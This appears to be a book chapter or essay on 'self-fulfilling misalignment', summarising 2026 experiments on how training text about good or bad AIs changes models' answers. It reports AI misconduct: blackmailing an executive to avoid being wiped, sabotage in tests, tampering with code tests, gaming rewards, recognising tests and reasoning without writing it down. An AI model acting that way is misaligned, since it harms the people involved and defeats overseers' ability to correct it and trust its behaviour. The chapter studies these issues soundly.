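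"Mere tool" is one of Maas's 55 comparisons, although it sounds literal and Vallor uses "tool" as though it were a plain description. The maker of a hammer is rarely liable for what a buyer does with it, so a company whose AI agent causes damage may be glad to call the agent a tool and blame the customer. Social media companies had a similar reason to prefer the name "technology companies" to "media companies", since Maas notes that such a label can decide which rules apply. Calling software a tool may also help workers, because an employer who admits that the scheduling software is only a tool can't claim that the software made the decision. Since the word can help either side in a lawsuit, knowing who benefits from it doesn't tell us whether it is accurate.

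How accurately "tool" describes an AI system depends on how much the system does without direction. In August 2026, the word was still a fair description of Claude in most of Anthropic's research and development work, but already a poor one in the roughly one quarter of that work that Claude was leading.

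## Experiments on models that have learned from stories about AI

Language models learn from text, including *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.*, plot summaries of *The Terminator* and many arguments about whether AI will turn on people. Stories about AI can therefore change the AI they describe, whereas writing about uranium doesn't change how its atoms split. Repeatedly describing AI as a rebellious servant may very slightly help to make it one.

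Bank runs work in a similar way. If enough customers hear a false rumour that their bank is about to fail, they take out their money and the bank does fail. In March 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner published an essay on the AI version, "self-fulfilling misalignment", and by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had run experiments on it.

### How a story could become a role

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and software adjusts it to improve later predictions. To predict the text of a thriller about a ship's computer well, it has to learn how ships' computers behave in thrillers. At this stage, the model can continue the lines of thousands of characters, including ships' computers, detectives and angry customers. In post-training, developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant.

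Post-training can't cover every situation. Suppose a user tells the assistant that the company will delete it tonight, and none of its post-training examples resembled this. According to the hypothesis, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI acts when somebody is about to delete it, and much of that came from writers who needed an exciting plot.

Something similar happens to Frankenstein's creature, who finds a copy of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, reads it as a true history and looks in it for somebody like himself. He considers Adam but often thinks Satan fits him better, because he is envious. A model, however, can continue a pattern without having a grievance.

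### Changing what a small model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data. Each model was very small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other non-human minds. They trained further models on the ordinary text plus extra documents, usually about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs facing a difficult choice behaved either well or badly. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news reports, film summaries and science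 fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In it, a model designing its own successor must choose whether to build in the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from textbook material, and the researchers had written no documents for them, so they showed whether an effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

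| What the model read | Misaligned answers, covered situations | Misaligned answers, other situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

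(For the last column, the researchers also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.)

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to the other situations and remained after post-training. They also worked when training included them only in a short final stage, with about a tenth as much extra text. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones.

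The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the 45 per cent score may reflect confusion as much as misalignment. The model trained on ordinary text also favoured answers for their position in the list more than the other models did. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, which cancels this bias but also pulls the score towards 50 per cent, and this may account for some of the gap between 45 and 31 per cent. The 74 per cent score is harder to explain this way because it is far above chance.

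After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout its earlier training gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. This seems backwards, but perhaps a model that has learned a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. If so, removing every frightening story from a model's training data could make it harder to correct. However, the model trained on the same kind of document only at the end still gave more misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

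The experiment doesn't show that novels are to blame either. The filter removed technical papers about dangerous AI as well as fiction, and it flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining data, probably including much that had little to do with AI. Longer fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, helped much less than the short documents did. Most of a novel describes scenery and other characters, while the short documents closely matched the test. So an essay about how an AI might deceive its developers could easily influence a model more than the story of the golem of Chełm does.

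### Stories and a constitution for Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with much more capable models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. They wanted to know why Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a simulation. In one version, a model handling a company's email learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe the model and is having an affair.

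The researchers considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, the model might have picked up a bad habit from the rest of its training, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which gave little guidance for acting alone with an email account, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

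Part of their evidence came from a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI was not called Claude. One would expect this if safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character and left other AI characters as pretraining had made them.

They then tried to improve those other characters. A model wrote stories about an AI that acts in line with *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. The stories were clearly fictional and none specifically targeted blackmail, but training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct in the simulations. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

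Some stories narrated the AI's reasons and feelings as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emotional detail mattered or any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

Reasons did matter in their other experiments. Training Sonnet 4 on cases very similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, only lowered misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself, worked just as well. This helps explain how a story could influence a model more than a list of rules, since a narrator can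 describe an action and give the reasons for it.

The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good responses. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

None of this proves that bad stories caused the blackmail, because extra training can improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that Claude had "most likely" picked up its expectations of AI from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) put the claim more strongly in its headline, but the article also quotes Anthropic's broader explanation, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which covers news, forum posts and safety research as well as films.

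A model can also learn about a character without adopting it. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model, did so.

### A retest at OpenAI

The effect looked much weaker when OpenAI tried the documents that Tice and colleagues had written. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

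On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though closer together. The order mostly disappeared in conversation. In tests of deception, sabotage of oversight and other misconduct, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The exception was blackmail, where the model trained on text about good AIs behaved better. But the model trained on text about bad AIs scored higher on a test of concern for human well-being.

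When the models acted as agents, the documents made no significant difference on average. These tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Across the conversational and agentic tests, further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the documents did.

OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. That would fit the reversed result in the smaller models. The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic used documents that explained a character in depth and then rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI used short scenarios and then rewarded correct answers to technical problems. A story's influence may last when later training supports it and fade when that training is about something else.

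Anthropic's staff have since sounded more doubtful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which included an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Lindsey's judgement is a good reason not to assume that training a model on a few thousand stories about kind AIs has given it the same character.

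### When the test is a story too

The blackmail test features an executive with a secret affair, an approaching deadline and a threatened machine, which would lead most readers to expect blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, the test may measure how well a model continues a thriller, which is a poor guide to how it would handle email at a real company where nothing so dramatic is happening.

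A model that behaves badly only when it believes a situation is fictional can still do harm if the situation is real. In the break-ins of 2026, Claude models attacked real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

Training on stories about AI may also make tests of a model's behaviour less reliable. OpenAI warns that documents about AI misconduct could make a model better at recognising a test instead of better behaved. Either change would produce the same score. Reading a model's written reasoning can sometimes show which change occurred, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic are therefore putting more work into examining what happens inside a model.

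### Imitation or reward

The main rival explanation is that misconduct comes from a badly chosen target, as in Russell's version of Midas. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes a check, so a model that finds a way to cheat gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. On this account, misconduct would appear even in a model trained on no text about AI.

Some behaviour clearly fits the reward explanation better than the imitation one. Models tamper with the tests on their own code, though few novels are about a machine that does this, and OpenAI's documents made no clear difference to the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Blackmail fits imitation better because it is common in fiction and a company is unlikely to reward it.

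Kutasov and colleagues argue that reward was not the cause of the blackmail, partly because misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning. But their tasks targeted harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding a model for finishing a job by any means. OpenAI's training on technical tasks is more relevant. Scores on the conversation tests generally improved during that training too, but scores on the blackmail test did not.

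Both causes could also operate together. Tice and colleagues discuss "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour comes to behave badly in general, and they cite a 2025 study in which learning to cheat for rewards had this effect. One possible reason is that rewarding cheating makes the model more likely to play an untrustworthy AI, and the model has already learned from stories in its pretraining data what else such a character does.

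An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both causes at once. Researchers would pretrain one model with stories about rebellious AI and another without them, and then give copies of each model either rewards that it could earn by cheating or rewards that it could not. This would produce four models, and the explanations make different predictions about three of them:

| Explanation | Stories, honest rewards | No stories, rewards for cheating | Stories and rewards for cheating |
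|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | misconduct like that in the stories | little misconduct | misconduct like that in the stories |
| Reward alone | little misconduct | cheating | cheating, and no more than without the stories |
| Reward chooses the role and stories fill it in | little misconduct | cheating, but little else | cheating, plus blackmail and other misconduct from the stories |

The fourth model, with no stories and honest rewards, would show how much misconduct remains without either cause. OpenAI has done half of this experiment by varying the stories while giving every model the same rewards. The full version would need several runs of each kind, since models can differ by chance. Tice and colleagues could afford only one of each, and each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, which a large company could afford. But models as small as theirs can't carry out long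 tasks with tools, so a convincing version would need larger models and cost much more.

### Influence without accuracy

Suppose the experiment showed that some models resist being switched off because they were trained on stories about machines that do. *The Terminator* would then have helped to cause the behaviour it portrays, but its explanation would still be wrong, because Skynet fights to survive and the models would be continuing a familiar pattern. The difference matters for fixing the problem. Better training text might change a pattern, but it might do little about a goal that makes survival useful.

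A successful prediction can be poor evidence that a story about AI is accurate. Someone who expected Claude to use blackmail because machines in films do such things would have been right about some tests in 2025. But if the films helped cause the blackmail, the correct prediction would not show how an AI trained on different text would behave.

Hermann's warning about human emotions in science fiction also needs a small correction, because a language model learns from what people read and so may act out resentment in a situation where a character in a story would. That doesn't show that the model feels anything, or that AI in general would act this way.

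Of the four features, stories mostly influence aims. Training a small model on descriptions of a superintelligence does not make it brilliant, and the models trained on extra documents about good AIs scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability. Similarly, *R.U.R.* won't stop an AI from doing research, and a story about a solitary golem won't make software hard to copy. A comparison that is wrong about these other features does not become accurate when more models are trained on it.

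Some texts about AI are meant to shape the AI they describe. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude to read, and used words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Anthropic admits that the document may describe Claude inaccurately in places, but it trains Claude to behave more like the description. The constitution is therefore more a plan than a description, and the right way to check it is to examine how the trained model behaves.

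Who writes these texts also matters for self-improving AI. Language models wrote the documents and stories in these experiments, and several Claude models contributed to the constitution. Like Asimov's computers, which hand on their purpose, a real model could pass on a picture of what an AI should be, including any mistakes, through training documents. A company that lets one model write stories for the next will need to check both the stories and the model that learns from them.
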